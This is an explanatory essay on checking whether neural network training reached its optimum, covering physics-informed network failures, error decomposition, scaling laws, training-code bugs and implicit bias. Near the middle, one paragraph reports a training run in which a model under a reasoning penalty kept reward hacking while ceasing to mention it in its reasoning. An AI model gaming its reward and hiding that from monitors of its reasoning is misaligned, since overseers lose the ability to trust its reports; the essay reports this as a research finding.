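The best-known failures of physics-informed networks come from Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*. They chose simple equations with known solutions and trained a network with four layers of 50 units on each, averaging the results over at least ten random starts. One was the convection equation,

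∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0,

which moves a shape along at speed β without changing it. The shape was a sine wave on a loop of length 2π, so the exact solution is sin(x − βt). The network did well when β was small. At β = 20 its relative error was 75 per cent, at β = 30 it was 90 per cent, and at β = 40 it was 96 per cent.

They found the same pattern for a reaction–diffusion equation,

∂u/∂t = ν ∂²u/∂x² + ρu(1 − u),

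in which a substance spreads out at a rate set by ν and grows towards 1 at a rate set by ρ. With ρ = 5, the relative error was 51 per cent for ν = 2 and 93 per cent for ν = 5.

Instability does not explain the convection result. Following the wave back to its start shows that the error at any point is at most the sum of the mismatch in the starting curve, the residual accumulated along the path, and the mismatch between the two ends of the loop each time the path crosses them. Even at β = 50, the path makes at most eight crossings in one unit of time, so if no mismatch or residual exceeded 0.001, the error would be at most 0.01. A network with an error of 90 per cent must therefore have substantially violated at least one of the conditions.

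Krishnapriyan and colleagues blamed the optimisation. When they plotted the loss around the trained weights, it was smooth for β = 1 and increasingly irregular for larger values, and they concluded that the optimiser had become stuck at a poor local minimum. They ruled out the size of the network because the same network reached good solutions when trained differently. In one method, they trained it with a small β, then raised β in stages, starting each stage from the previous weights. This cut the error at β = 30 from 90 to 2 per cent. In another, the network learned the solution over a short stretch of time, and its final output became the starting condition for the next stretch, much as in Euler's method. For reaction–diffusion with ν = 5, this cut the error from 93 to 2.4 per cent.

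Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, offer a simpler explanation. Deep-learning software normally stores numbers in single precision, to about seven significant digits. The optimiser in these experiments stops when its changes fall below a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. Near 1, the smallest change that single precision can register is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so rounding can wipe out small improvements and make the optimiser stop too early. In double precision, the smallest change is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Xu and colleagues trained a plain physics-informed network on four standard problems in both precisions. The network had three layers of 512 units and was far larger than the one from 2021.

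| Problem | Loss, single | Error, single | Loss, double | Error, double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 50 | 0.0133 | 69% | 0.000005 | 0.6% |
| Reaction, ρ = 5 | 0.1991 | 98% | 0.000010 | 2.7% |
| Wave | 0.0174 | 27% | 0.000042 | 0.8% |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.4703 | 97% | 0.000013 | 1.6% |

In single precision, the convection network failed from all 2,000 random starts tried. When the weights from a failed run were trained further in double precision, the loss fell a little and the error fell steeply. This is hard to reconcile with the run having been stuck in a local minimum, separated by a barrier from the true solution. Double precision also worked for convection at β = 100. The failures still occur with ordinary settings, but more accurate arithmetic removes them on these test problems.

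The figures that Xu and colleagues report suggest that the loss did distinguish failed runs from successful ones. The failed runs had losses between about 400 and 36,000 times those of the successful runs, although Xu and colleagues describe the failed runs' losses as near zero and treat the failures as cases in which a low loss hides a large error. In the reaction problem, the failed runs had a loss of 0.199. A network that returned zero everywhere would do almost as well, with a loss of about 0.22 if the terms have equal weight, because it would satisfy the reaction equation exactly and miss only the starting curve. Since the minimum of the loss is zero and the successful runs got within 0.00001 of it, 0.199 was a clear sign that training hadn't finished.

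### Past the last collocation point

With y(0) = 1, the equation y′ = −y determines the solution at every t, including y(2) = 0.1353. A loss with collocation points only between 0 and 1 does not check the equation at t = 2. The quadratic fitted with this loss reaches its minimum at t = 1.52 and then increases, whereas the true solution keeps decaying.

| t | True value | Quadratic | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
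| 1 | 0.368 | 0.352 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.266 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.339 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 2.219 | 3.79 |

Replacing the quadratic with a more flexible network does not supply the missing information. For the equation y′ = a, whose solution is a straight line, Langer constructs a network with one hidden unit and a loss of exactly zero. Its output follows the line up to the last collocation point but can become constant anywhere beyond it.

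The growing residuals in the last column show the problem. The programmer can fix it without new data by placing collocation points out to t = 2 and training again.

This remedy is not available for networks fitted to data alone. In *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, Rowan (2026) trained ten networks from different random weights on noiseless samples of the same curve, and repeated this for three widths of the sampled region. The networks matched the curve within the sampled region but mostly disagreed with one another outside it. Widening the region only moved the place where the disagreement began.

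### Fitting an equation or learning the whole map

An engineer who knows the form of an equation but not its coefficients can fit them to data. The three points from the decay curve, 1, 0.6065 and 0.3679, are enough to find that k = 1 in y′ = −ky, and the equation then gives 0.1353 at t = 2. The straight line fitted to the same points, 0.974 − 0.632t, gives −0.29, a negative amount of material.

Rowan makes this comparison on a harder problem. The task is to predict a steady pattern u, such as a concentration across a plate, from the source f that feeds it. The data come from numerical solutions of the Allen–Cahn equation,

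κ∇²u + σu(1 − u²) + f = 0,

where the first term spreads the substance out and the second pushes it towards one of two phases. Rowan trained four models on sources from a limited region and then tried them on sources from outside it:

- the Allen–Cahn equation itself, with κ and σ to be fitted;
- a sum of nine candidate terms, such as u³ and the slopes of u, in which the fit should set most of the coefficients to zero;
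- a differential equation in which a neural network replaces the known terms;
- a *neural operator*, a network that goes straight from the source to the pattern without solving any equation.

All four worked inside the training region. Outside it, the first two stayed close to the true response, while the two that used networks drifted away. The neural operator held up better than the differential equation with a network inside it, so the general structure of an equation did not help by itself. Rowan presents these results as plots without error sizes, so it is hard to judge how large the differences were.

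Rowan concludes that a model can predict beyond its training region only if its mathematical form includes that of the process that produced the data, and the data uniquely determine its coefficients. On this view, no amount of data can make up for a modeller's choice of the wrong form. Rowan concedes that it is unclear how to prove this, but argues that a model of the wrong form would have to be "extraordinarily lucky" to be right outside its training region.

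The claim seems too strong as stated. Rowan counts a model as generalising if its error stays within a chosen tolerance over a chosen range outside the training region. A model of the wrong form can meet that standard for some distance. The quadratic is still within 0.05 of the decay curve at t = 1.5, although its last collocation point is at t = 1.

The experiment also gave the fitted equation an advantage that engineers often lack. The data came from the Allen–Cahn equation, so the first model already had the right form, and the list of nine terms included every term needed. An engineer might instead have data from a chemical whose molecules disappear by reacting in pairs. Its concentration y obeys y′ = −y², and starting from 1 it is 1/(1 + t), or 0.667 at t = 0.5 and 0.5 at t = 1. If the engineer assumes y′ = −ky with the same starting value, the best fit is k = 0.73. The fitted curve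 misses the data by less than 0.03, but at t = 10 it gives 0.0007, while the true concentration is 0.091, more than a hundred times higher.

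## How can one check that training reached the optimum?

Most training objectives contain no equation, so an engineer can verify only the minimisation. A trained model can miss the lowest possible loss because its formula is too simple, because it had too few examples, or because training stopped too soon. To know whether training worked, the engineer has to tell these causes apart.

### Where excess loss comes from

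If the training distribution D covers all times from 0 to 1 equally, the decay curve itself has an average loss of zero over D, and the best straight line, 0.943 − 0.622t, has a loss of 0.00053. This loss is the *approximation error*, which comes from restricting the model to a line. The line that best fits the three training points on the curve, 0.974 − 0.632t, has a loss of 0.00122 over D. The extra 0.00069 is the *estimation error*, which comes from fitting to three points rather than the whole curve. If gradient descent stops before it reaches that line, the further change in loss is the *optimisation error*.

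In symbols, let f* be the best function of any kind, g the best model in the chosen family, g_n the family's best model on the n training examples, and f the model that training returned. Then

L_D(f) − L_D(f*) = [L_D(f) − L_D(g_n)] + [L_D(g_n) − L_D(g)] + [L_D(g) − L_D(f*)],

where the brackets hold the optimisation, estimation and approximation errors in that order. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), developed a framework that takes account of approximate optimisation, which earlier analyses had mostly left out.

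Two of the three errors have close counterparts in simulation. Approximation error resembles discretisation error, because a grid of a given spacing, like a line, can represent only certain shapes. Optimisation error is similar to the error left when large simulations solve their algebraic equations by repeated correction and stop once the corrections become small.

Euler's method has no estimation error, because the program has the equation available at every step. The closest equivalent is sampling noise, which arises in the Deep Ritz Method. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method, which trains a network to minimise an energy like the elastic band's and estimates the integral from random points. The programmer can reduce the error by drawing more points, whereas a team with too few glacier measurements has to return to Greenland to collect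 more.

### The Objective Satisfaction Assumption

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give a name to a belief that they think runs through machine learning: that training produces a model which actually satisfies its objective. Their Objective Satisfaction Assumption holds if the trained model is one of the functions that minimise L_D, out of all possible functions. They argue that it almost surely fails in practice, however well the designers chose the objective. Networks are finite, so some approximation error remains. Real data are limited and often biased, which leaves estimation error. Computing time runs out, or the developers stop training early on purpose, and this leaves optimisation error. (Some writers call the total "inner misalignment".)

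They also mention that a recommendation system changes what its users watch, and so changes the data on which its developers will train the next version. The objective then shifts as the model changes, and there may be no fixed optimum to reach. Simulations rarely face this problem, because the system being simulated, such as a glacier, usually does not respond to the simulation.

The conclusion is right, but hardly any numerical method could meet that standard. Euler's method doesn't solve its equation exactly either, and people accept it because they can work out from theory how large the error is. For a trained network, it is likewise more useful to know how far it is from the optimum, and a proof that the distance isn't zero doesn't show how large it is.

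Maier and colleagues also state that all three terms are at least zero. This follows from the definitions for approximation and estimation error, but not for optimisation error, because g_n is the best model on the training data and another model in the family may do better on D. The straight line is an example. The table shows gradient descent from zero weights, with the same step size as before.

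| Steps | Loss on the three points | Loss over D |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01136 | 0.00505 |
| 128 | 0.00150 | 0.00113 |
| 1,000 | 0.00133 | 0.00122 |

Between step 128 and step 1,000, the training loss falls and the loss over D rises. Stopping at step 128 would leave an optimisation error of 0.00017 measured on the training data and −0.00009 on D.

The effect can be far larger. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a classifier that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability for one of two labels. The labels are noisy, so no classifier can always be right, but this one has at least as many weights as training examples, so it can still classify all of those examples correctly. Its loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is positive if the classifier favours the correct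 label and negative if it favours the wrong one, and the size of m grows with the classifier's confidence. Once m is positive for every training example, multiplying all the weights by a constant above 1 lowers the training loss again. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the weights indefinitely, and the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. Some of these confident predictions are wrong on new examples, and the loss on each of those is roughly the size of m.

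Wu and colleagues proved that the excess loss on D grows without limit as training continues, but shrinks to zero as the number of examples increases if training stops at a well-chosen time. The stopping time in the theorem depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so practitioners have to choose theirs by watching the loss on held-out data. In this case g_n doesn't exist, because the training loss approaches zero without reaching it.

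Part of the argument about the assumption survives. The sum of the estimation and optimisation errors still can't be negative, because f belongs to the family and g is the family's best member. So the assumption fails whenever the family lacks a perfect model. But a negative optimisation error could cancel a positive estimation error, so Maier and colleagues are wrong that any single nonzero term is enough to break the assumption. Exact cancellation is unlikely, so their practical conclusion barely changes. A more serious consequence for verification is that a run that gets closer to the optimum of its training loss may produce a worse model by the measure the designers care about.

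Jiao and colleagues avoid the problem by defining optimisation error on the training loss, where it can't be negative. However, the three errors then no longer add up exactly to the excess loss, and their sum is only an upper limit on it. Many of the classical analyses they survey assume the optimisation error is zero.

### Proving that a model is optimal

For the straight line, it is easy to prove that training came close to the optimum. The training loss is a bowl-shaped function of the two weights, so it has one lowest point, and the slope of the loss limits how far above the minimum it can be, even if the best line is unknown. If s is the size of this slope, taking both weights together, the loss is at most 1.93s² above the minimum. After 128 steps, s is 0.0093, so the excess is at most 0.00017.

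Functions with this bowl shape are called convex. A neural network's loss is usually not convex in its weights, but Pilanci and Ergen, in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020), found an exact convex form of the training problem for two-layer networks. The units in these networks output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each unit is off for some training examples and on for the rest. For a given on/off pattern, its output is a plain weighted sum. The reformulation lists every possible pattern and gives each its own weights. With a penalty on large weights, and enough units, the convex problem has the same minimum loss as the original. A convex solver can also compute a lower bound on that minimum. If a trained network's loss is close to the bound, it is provably close to the minimum too.

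The number of patterns grows too quickly for this method to work on most large problems. Three training points on a line allow only six patterns, because a unit can switch on or off only once as t increases. With a thousand examples and ten inputs, there can be more than 10²³. Ergen and Pilanci extended the approach to some image-processing networks with two and three layers in *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020), but such certificates are still limited to small or specially structured problems. They also cover only the loss on the training data, not the estimation error.

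### Slopes and repeated runs

Without convexity, a small slope is much weaker evidence that training reached the optimum. Suppose someone fits the decay curve with a single unit, c · max(0, wt + b), and training begins at w = −1 and b = −1. The unit outputs zero at all three training points. Small changes to c, w or b don't change the loss, so every slope is zero and gradient descent never updates them. The loss stays at 0.501, the same as for a model that always outputs zero.

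The slope can also be misleadingly large. At the best line, the slopes for the constant a from the three training points are −0.052, 0.103 and −0.052, which cancel. Stochastic gradient descent with one example at a time uses only one of these slopes at each step, so it keeps moving the weights even at the optimum. Practitioners reduce the step size towards the end of training to damp this movement, but then the loss levels off partly because the steps are small.

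Another check is to train several times from different random weights. If one run ends with a loss of 0.20 and another with 0.15, the first is at least 0.05 above the minimum. Matching losses are only weak evidence that the runs reached the minimum, since all of them may have failed for the same reason, as the physics-informed network for convection did in single precision. Runs with equal losses can also behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

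### Predicting the loss of a large run

The developers of large language models can't afford many full-size runs, so they train a series of small models and extrapolate. The fitted formula is called a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues published one of the best known in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

loss = E + A/N^α + B/T^β,

where N is the number of weights and T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The terms correspond roughly to the errors above. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^α is the cost of a finite model, and B/T^β is the cost of training for finitely many steps on finitely many tokens. If a large run ends near the predicted loss, the developers have some evidence that nothing went wrong at the larger scale.

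Fitting a scaling law to training runs resembles the step-halving test for a simulation, but the engineer testing a simulation knows more beforehand. For Euler's method, theory gives an error exponent of 1, and a manufactured solution supplies the exact answer. In a scaling law, the exponents α and β and the limit E all come from the runs being checked.

In the mistyped program from the first section, the gaps between the four successive answers shrink by factors of 2.07 and 2.03. Fitting a limit and an exponent to those answers would give an exponent close to 1 and a limit near 0.3716, and the fitted curve could predict the next run accurately. But that limit is the answer to the wrong equation, and only a comparison with the true value reveals the mistake. Similarly, a fault that affects small and large training runs alike will change the fitted constants, and the prediction will still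 be accurate.

Fitted exponents are also uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, reconstructed much of the data from a published plot and obtained 0.35 and 0.37. Ten times as much text cuts the last term by a factor of 1.9 with the original β and 2.3 with the new one. The original team attributed the discrepancy to the optimiser used to fit the formula, which had stopped before reaching the best fit.

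Some networks do have derived exponents. For regression with bounded noise, Jiao and colleagues describe networks whose average squared error falls with the number of examples n at least as fast as n^(−2β/(2β+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. Here β measures the smoothness of the unknown function, and d is the number of inputs. With β = 2, doubling the data divides this bound by 1.74 for one input, but by only 1.22 for ten. This exponent can't be used to check a program as Euler's can, because it is a guarantee for the hardest functions of that smoothness, and a correct program may well converge faster on an easier one. The result also assumes that training finds the exact minimum. Jiao and colleagues also present analyses that include the training procedure, but only for an architecture made of many small networks side by side.

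### Stopping early on purpose

Developers of large models usually do not try to reach the optimum. When data are scarce, it makes sense to minimise the training loss as far as possible, or until held-out loss rises. When computing time is scarce, the last small improvements may not justify the time they take. Bottou's lecture slides distinguish small-scale from large-scale learning by whether examples or computing time run out first. In the large-scale case, a developer has to choose the size of the model, the number of examples and the accuracy of the optimisation together, because computing time used for one is unavailable for the others.

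Hoffmann and colleagues found that, to get the lowest loss from the available computation, developers should increase the number of weights and the number of training tokens in roughly equal proportion as computation grows. A model trained this way would still improve with further training, but a larger model trained with the same total computation would reach a lower loss.

Engineers make a similar compromise when they stop an iterative solver early. If the grid already causes an error of 0.001, reducing the solver's error to 0.000000001 wastes time. They can choose a sensible stopping point because they can estimate both errors. Language model developers rely mostly on the scaling law, so they verify only that training reached the planned loss.

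### Checking the training code

A disappointing loss may also come from a bug. Gradient descent depends on correct slopes, and one can test a slope directly by raising one weight by a small amount h, recomputing the loss, and dividing the change in loss by h. For the line with both weights at zero, the slope with respect to a is −1.3163. An h of 0.01 gives −1.3063, and an h of 0.001 gives −1.3153. The error shrinks in proportion to h, which matches the rate derived from theory, so this is a convergence test. (If h is too small, rounding spoils the result.) If the programmer had left out a factor of 2, the code would give −0.6581 and the mismatch would be obvious. The test shows that the slopes belong to the loss in the program, but not that the program uses the intended loss.

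Jakeman and colleagues recommend another test, which resembles the method of manufactured solutions. The tester gives a network random weights, uses it to generate training data, and then trains a fresh network on that data. The tester then knows that the lowest possible loss is zero and can compute the right answer for any input. For a line, the tester might choose 2 − t, generate the values 2, 1.5 and 1, and check that training recovers the weights 2 and −1. For a network, comparing predictions is safer than comparing weights, because swapping two units in a layer changes the list of weights without changing the function.

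A failure here is hard to interpret, because the optimiser may be stuck even though the code is correct. The test can also miss a mistake in how the program averages the loss, because a perfect fit, when one exists, remains the best fit however the program weights the examples. Suppose a bug makes the middle training point count double. Training on the manufactured data still recovers 2 − t exactly, but on the decay curve, where no line fits perfectly, the same bug moves the constant from 0.974 to 0.961.

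They also advise varying one thing at a time and reporting how the error changes. Repeating the training with different random seeds measures the effect of optimisation, drawing new training sets measures the effect of sampling, and enlarging the model and the data shows whether the error is still falling. They want these studies done first on simple manufactured problems and then on realistic benchmarks, at least for the model size that people will use. They consider a single test-set score insufficient because it contains none of this information. Polynomial fits have essentially no optimisation error, since a computer can find the best coefficients to within rounding. Convergence theory also exists for a few methods, including polynomial expansions and Gaussian processes, and they think a proper convergence test is already feasible for these.

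### When the program minimises something else

In October 2024 Unsloth, a company that makes software for training language models, publicised a mistake in code for a technique called gradient accumulation. As Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* explains, a computer without enough memory for a batch of 32 texts can process four batches of 8, add up the slopes and then change the weights once. The result should be the same as processing all 32 together. But the loss for text is an average over tokens, and texts differ in length. Suppose one small batch has 10 tokens with a total loss of 30, and another has 90 tokens with a total loss of 90. The correct average is 120/100 = 1.2. The faulty code averaged each batch separately, giving 3 and 1, and then averaged those to get 2, so each token in the short batch counted nine times as much as a token in the long one.

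Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) credits Zhaofeng with noticing the problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it. More precise arithmetic made no difference, which counted against the popular theory that rounding errors were the cause. Unsloth trained with the same 16 texts per update, divided up in different ways, and got different loss curves. The curves coincided when they removed the division by the number of tokens, which showed that this division was the cause. They then corrected their own software and worked with Hugging Face to correct its training library.

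Unsloth also offers a proof that the faulty loss is always higher when lengths differ, but the proof assumes that texts have the same total loss whatever their length. If the short batch in the example had a total loss of 10 and the long one 270, the faulty average would still be 2, which is lower than the correct average of 2.8. The mistake came to light because two ways of computing the same quantity gave different results. A slope test would have missed it, because the slopes matched the faulty loss, and the loss fell during training as usual.

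Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used to train its R1-Zero model to reason. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. The intended objective is the expected score, which does not depend on length. Liu and colleagues pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that GRPO's formula divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 100 tokens gets, so the formula favours longer wrong answers and, for the same reason, shorter correct ones.

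R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, and many people took this as a sign that its reasoning was improving. Liu and colleagues argue that the division by length may account for part of the growth. GRPO also divides by the spread of scores within each group, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions to make Dr. GRPO, then used each method to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the score had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, while accuracy stayed about as high.

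Liu and colleagues then examined five open-source implementations of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, whose published formula contains no division by length. All five divided by length anyway. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the habit over from earlier training on text, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. Checking the code against the formula would have found this error, but it would not have flagged the division in GRPO, because GRPO's formula includes it.

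It is less clear how much the bias affects other findings. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected method to repeat a comparison of training on correct and incorrect answers, and found the same trends. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes Dr. GRPO and a rival correction as partial remedies that "remain heuristic", and proposes learning the token weights during training.

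*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designers did not want, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes. The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

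In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about level, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Training had reduced the quantity that the program penalised, and anyone judging the run by the model's reasoning would have seen an improvement.

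## Why does reaching the optimum not fix behaviour on new kinds of input?

Even if a training run has no bugs and reaches the lowest possible loss, we still know little about how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. The equation y′ = −y has to hold at every t, so a curve that violates it only at t = 7 is still not a solution. A training objective, by contrast, is an average over the training distribution D, so an input that D never contains has zero weight. Two models that agree on every input in D therefore have the same loss, even if they disagree everywhere else.

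Rare inputs do count towards the average loss, in proportion to their frequency. So if the mix of inputs changes but no input becomes more than c times as common as it was in D, the average loss can grow at most c-fold. If an input that made up 1 per cent of D now makes up everything, c is 100. If D never contained an input that now appears, no finite c is large enough, so the limit no longer applies.

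The model still gives an answer on new kinds of input. A straight line fitted to data between t = 0 and t = 1 has a value at t = 50, which depends on the choice of a line as well as on the data. The model's behaviour there comes from the model family and the training procedure, and the objective affects it only through them.

### Well-posed problems

In 1902 Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for what mathematicians now call a well-posed problem: a solution exists, there is only one, and a small change in the data changes it only slightly. The equation y′ = −y with y(0) = 1 meets all three. Starting from 1.01 instead of 1 changes the value at t = 1 by 0.0037.

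The checks on simulations rely on these conditions. A convergence test makes sense only if there is one solution to approach. If tiny changes in the data could change the solution completely, rounding errors could too.

Training can violate any of the three. The classifier whose loss approaches zero without reaching it has no optimum. The decay data has too many optima, because more than one curve passes through all three points. The third condition can fail even in tiny problems. For example, the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might have two training examples, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), both with the output 1. Only the weights (1, 0) fit them exactly. If someone records the second output as 1.01, the only exact fit is (0, 1). This 1 per cent change in one label moves all the weight from the first feature to the second and changes the prediction for the input (1, 0) from 1 to 0.

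A common remedy is to restrict the model family. *Support Vector Machines with Applications* explains that a best model exists if the family is compact, which for a model with finitely many weights means roughly that the weights are bounded. It adds that the best model is unique if the family is convex, meaning that any blend of two models in the family is also in the family. For squared error, though, this can only mean that all the best models give the same outputs on the inputs in D. They can still differ on other inputs.

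### Two features that always agree

The same model shows how such ties arise. The designers want the output to equal x₁, but in the training data the two features are always equal. Half the inputs are (1, 1) and half are (−1, −1). (CoinRun, a video game that alignment researchers have used, had a similar tie, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels.) With a factor of one half to keep the slopes simple, the loss is

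L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has zero loss. These pairs include the intended weights, (1, 0), but also (0, 1), which ignores x₁, and (101, −100). Restricting the weights to w₁² + w₂² ≤ 4 makes the family of models compact and convex, but infinitely many models in it still have zero loss.

The slope of the loss is w₁ + w₂ − 1 for both weights, so each step of gradient descent changes them by the same amount and their difference stays the same. From (0, 0), training ends at (0.5, 0.5). From (0, 1), the slopes are already zero, so the weights don't move. On the new input (1, 0), these two models predict 0.5 and 0, where the designers wanted 1. Training for longer, or on more examples of the same kind, would not change either prediction. Gradient descent reaches the intended weights only if w₁ starts exactly 1 above w₂.

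Adding a small penalty on large weights, 0.01 × ½(w₁² + w₂²), makes the problem well-posed, meaning that its solution is unique and stable. Training then ends at (0.4975, 0.4975) from any start, but the model's prediction for (1, 0) is still about half what it should be.

The equal weights depend on the units, so they aren't evidence about the features either. Recording x₂ in a unit one-third the size changes the training inputs to (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Training from zero then ends at weights (0.1, 0.3), which predict 0.1 for the input (1, 0). With a unit three times the original size, the weights end at (0.9, 0.3) and the prediction is 0.9.

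Now suppose that 1 per cent of the training inputs are (1, 0), with a correct output of 1. The intended weights become the only optimum, but the weights (0.5, 0.5) have a loss of 0.01 × ½ × 0.5² = 0.00125, compared with 0.5 at the start. The loss is shaped like a long valley that curves about 400 times less along its floor, towards the intended weights, than across it. The table shows gradient descent from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1.

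| Steps | Loss | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.00118 | 0.515 |
| 1,000 | 0.00046 | 0.698 |
| 5,000 | 0.0000085 | 0.959 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000006 | 0.997 |

The first 50 steps remove 99.8 per cent of the loss but move the prediction barely past halfway. A developer who stops when the loss curve looks flat gets a model that is nearly optimal on D and badly wrong on one kind of input. If every input were (1, 0), the weights (0.5, 0.5) would have a loss of 0.125. That is exactly 100 times their loss on D, the largest ratio that the simple limit allows.

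### Networks that can fit any labels

Large networks have far more ties. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They replaced the training labels with random ones, so there was nothing left to learn except the list of labels. They then trained several standard networks on this data without changing the training settings.

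A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, learned to give every training image its random label. It scored 9.8 per cent on the test images, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted every training image, but scored 85.8 per cent on the test. Fitting the random labels took only a few times longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger network trained on random labels scored 95.2 per cent on the training images and 0.1 per cent on the test images. The networks could even fit images made of random pixels.

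A network this flexible must have optima that fail badly on new inputs. One way to build them, which Zhang and colleagues mention for linear models, is to make the model fit the training data and also random labels on the test inputs. The resulting model has the lowest possible training error but does no better than chance on the test. It scores the same on the training objective as a network that gets most of the test right.

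These test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the experiments don't test unfamiliar inputs. They do show that reaching an optimum doesn't by itself explain good results on ordinary new examples. The classical explanation is that the model family is simple, since a simple family that fits the training data well should also fit new data from the same source. One defence of this explanation is that a large network in effect uses only a simple part of what it could represent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the random-label results also count against this defence, because a network using only a simple family should have failed to fit random labels.

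Penalties and other explicit restraints cannot fully explain why networks generalise either. When Zhang and colleagues switched them all off, the networks still generalised fairly well, although the ImageNet network's test accuracy fell from 77.8 to 59.8 per cent.

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, asked whether ordinary training could end at a bad optimum. They first trained networks on altered copies of the training images with random labels, then on the original images with the correct labels until the networks fitted those. On CIFAR10, a ResNet18 network reached 100 per cent training accuracy both after the random-label training and from an ordinary random start, but its test accuracy was 56.0 per cent after the random-label training and 84.8 per cent from the ordinary start. Each figure is an average over five runs.

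The spoiled start works much like the weights (0, 1) in the two-feature example. Training changed the weights only enough to fit the correct labels. They moved by about 0.2 times their final size from the spoiled start, compared with 0.95 times from a random one.

The damage was easy to repair. When training began from the spoiled start, adding random crops and flips of the images raised test accuracy to 89.4 per cent. Adding a penalty on large weights raised it further to 94.2 per cent, almost the same as the 94.7 per cent from a random start. Liu and colleagues conclude that these explicit measures matter more than researchers had thought. This is hard to reconcile with the view that they are optional, but the two experiments differ in where training began. A model trained from an ordinary start already generalises, and the measures improve it, but without them a model trained from a spoiled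 start generalises poorly.

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks first trained on random labels sometimes did better afterwards on new images with real labels, because they had learned properties of the images. In other conditions, the later layers had become too specialised to the random task, and the earlier training made performance worse.

### The optimum that gradient descent approaches

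A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to return some optima rather than others. For linear models with squared error, this bias is known exactly. Gradient descent started from zero ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the two-feature example, that fit is (0.5, 0.5), where the sum is 0.5, compared with 1 for (1, 0).

However, small weights are an unreliable sign of a good model. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a method of this kind and got a test error of 1.2 per cent. Processing the images first halved the error but increased the size of the weights, measured by the square root of that sum, from about 220 to 390.

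*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known result about implicit bias. It concerns a linear classifier, which assigns one of two labels according to whether a weighted sum of the features is positive or negative. The training data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. Usually many choices do, each with its own boundary between the two classes. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

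They proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss, the ln(1 + e^(−m)) of the early-stopping example, approaches the boundary with the largest possible margin, although nothing in the loss mentions margins. When m is large, meaning that the classifier is confident and correct, the loss is close to e^(−m). An example with m = 5 therefore pulls on the weights about 150 times as hard as one with m = 10. As the weights grow, only the examples nearest the boundary have any real influence, and each step moves the boundary away from them. After t steps the weights are

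w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder that grows far more slowly,

where ŵ is the direction with the largest margin. The starting weights stop mattering in the long run, unlike in the two-feature example with squared error.

Convergence can be very slow, though. After t steps, the loss has shrunk in proportion to 1/t, but for nearly all data sets the distance from the best direction has shrunk only in proportion to 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves that distance, so the boundary can still be moving when the loss appears to have levelled off. The limit also depends on the algorithm. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, an optimiser widely used for neural networks, has a different bias even with the same objective.

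According to *Position* (2026), mathematicians have since extended the result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant only rescales the output. Experiments on small image collections found that the margin kept growing after the training error reached zero. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the theorem to explain why some classifiers do well on new examples. Standard theory guarantees a low error for classifiers with large margins, but only on new examples from D.

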